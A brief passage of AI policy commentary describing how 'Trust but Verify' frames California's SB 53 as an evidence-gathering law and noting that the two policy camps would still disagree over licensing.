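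*Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a law that gathers evidence for later decisions without forbidding much. Supporters of evidence-based policy and Casper's side could both accept that purpose, but they would still disagree about licensing, where a mistake in either direction would do far more harm.
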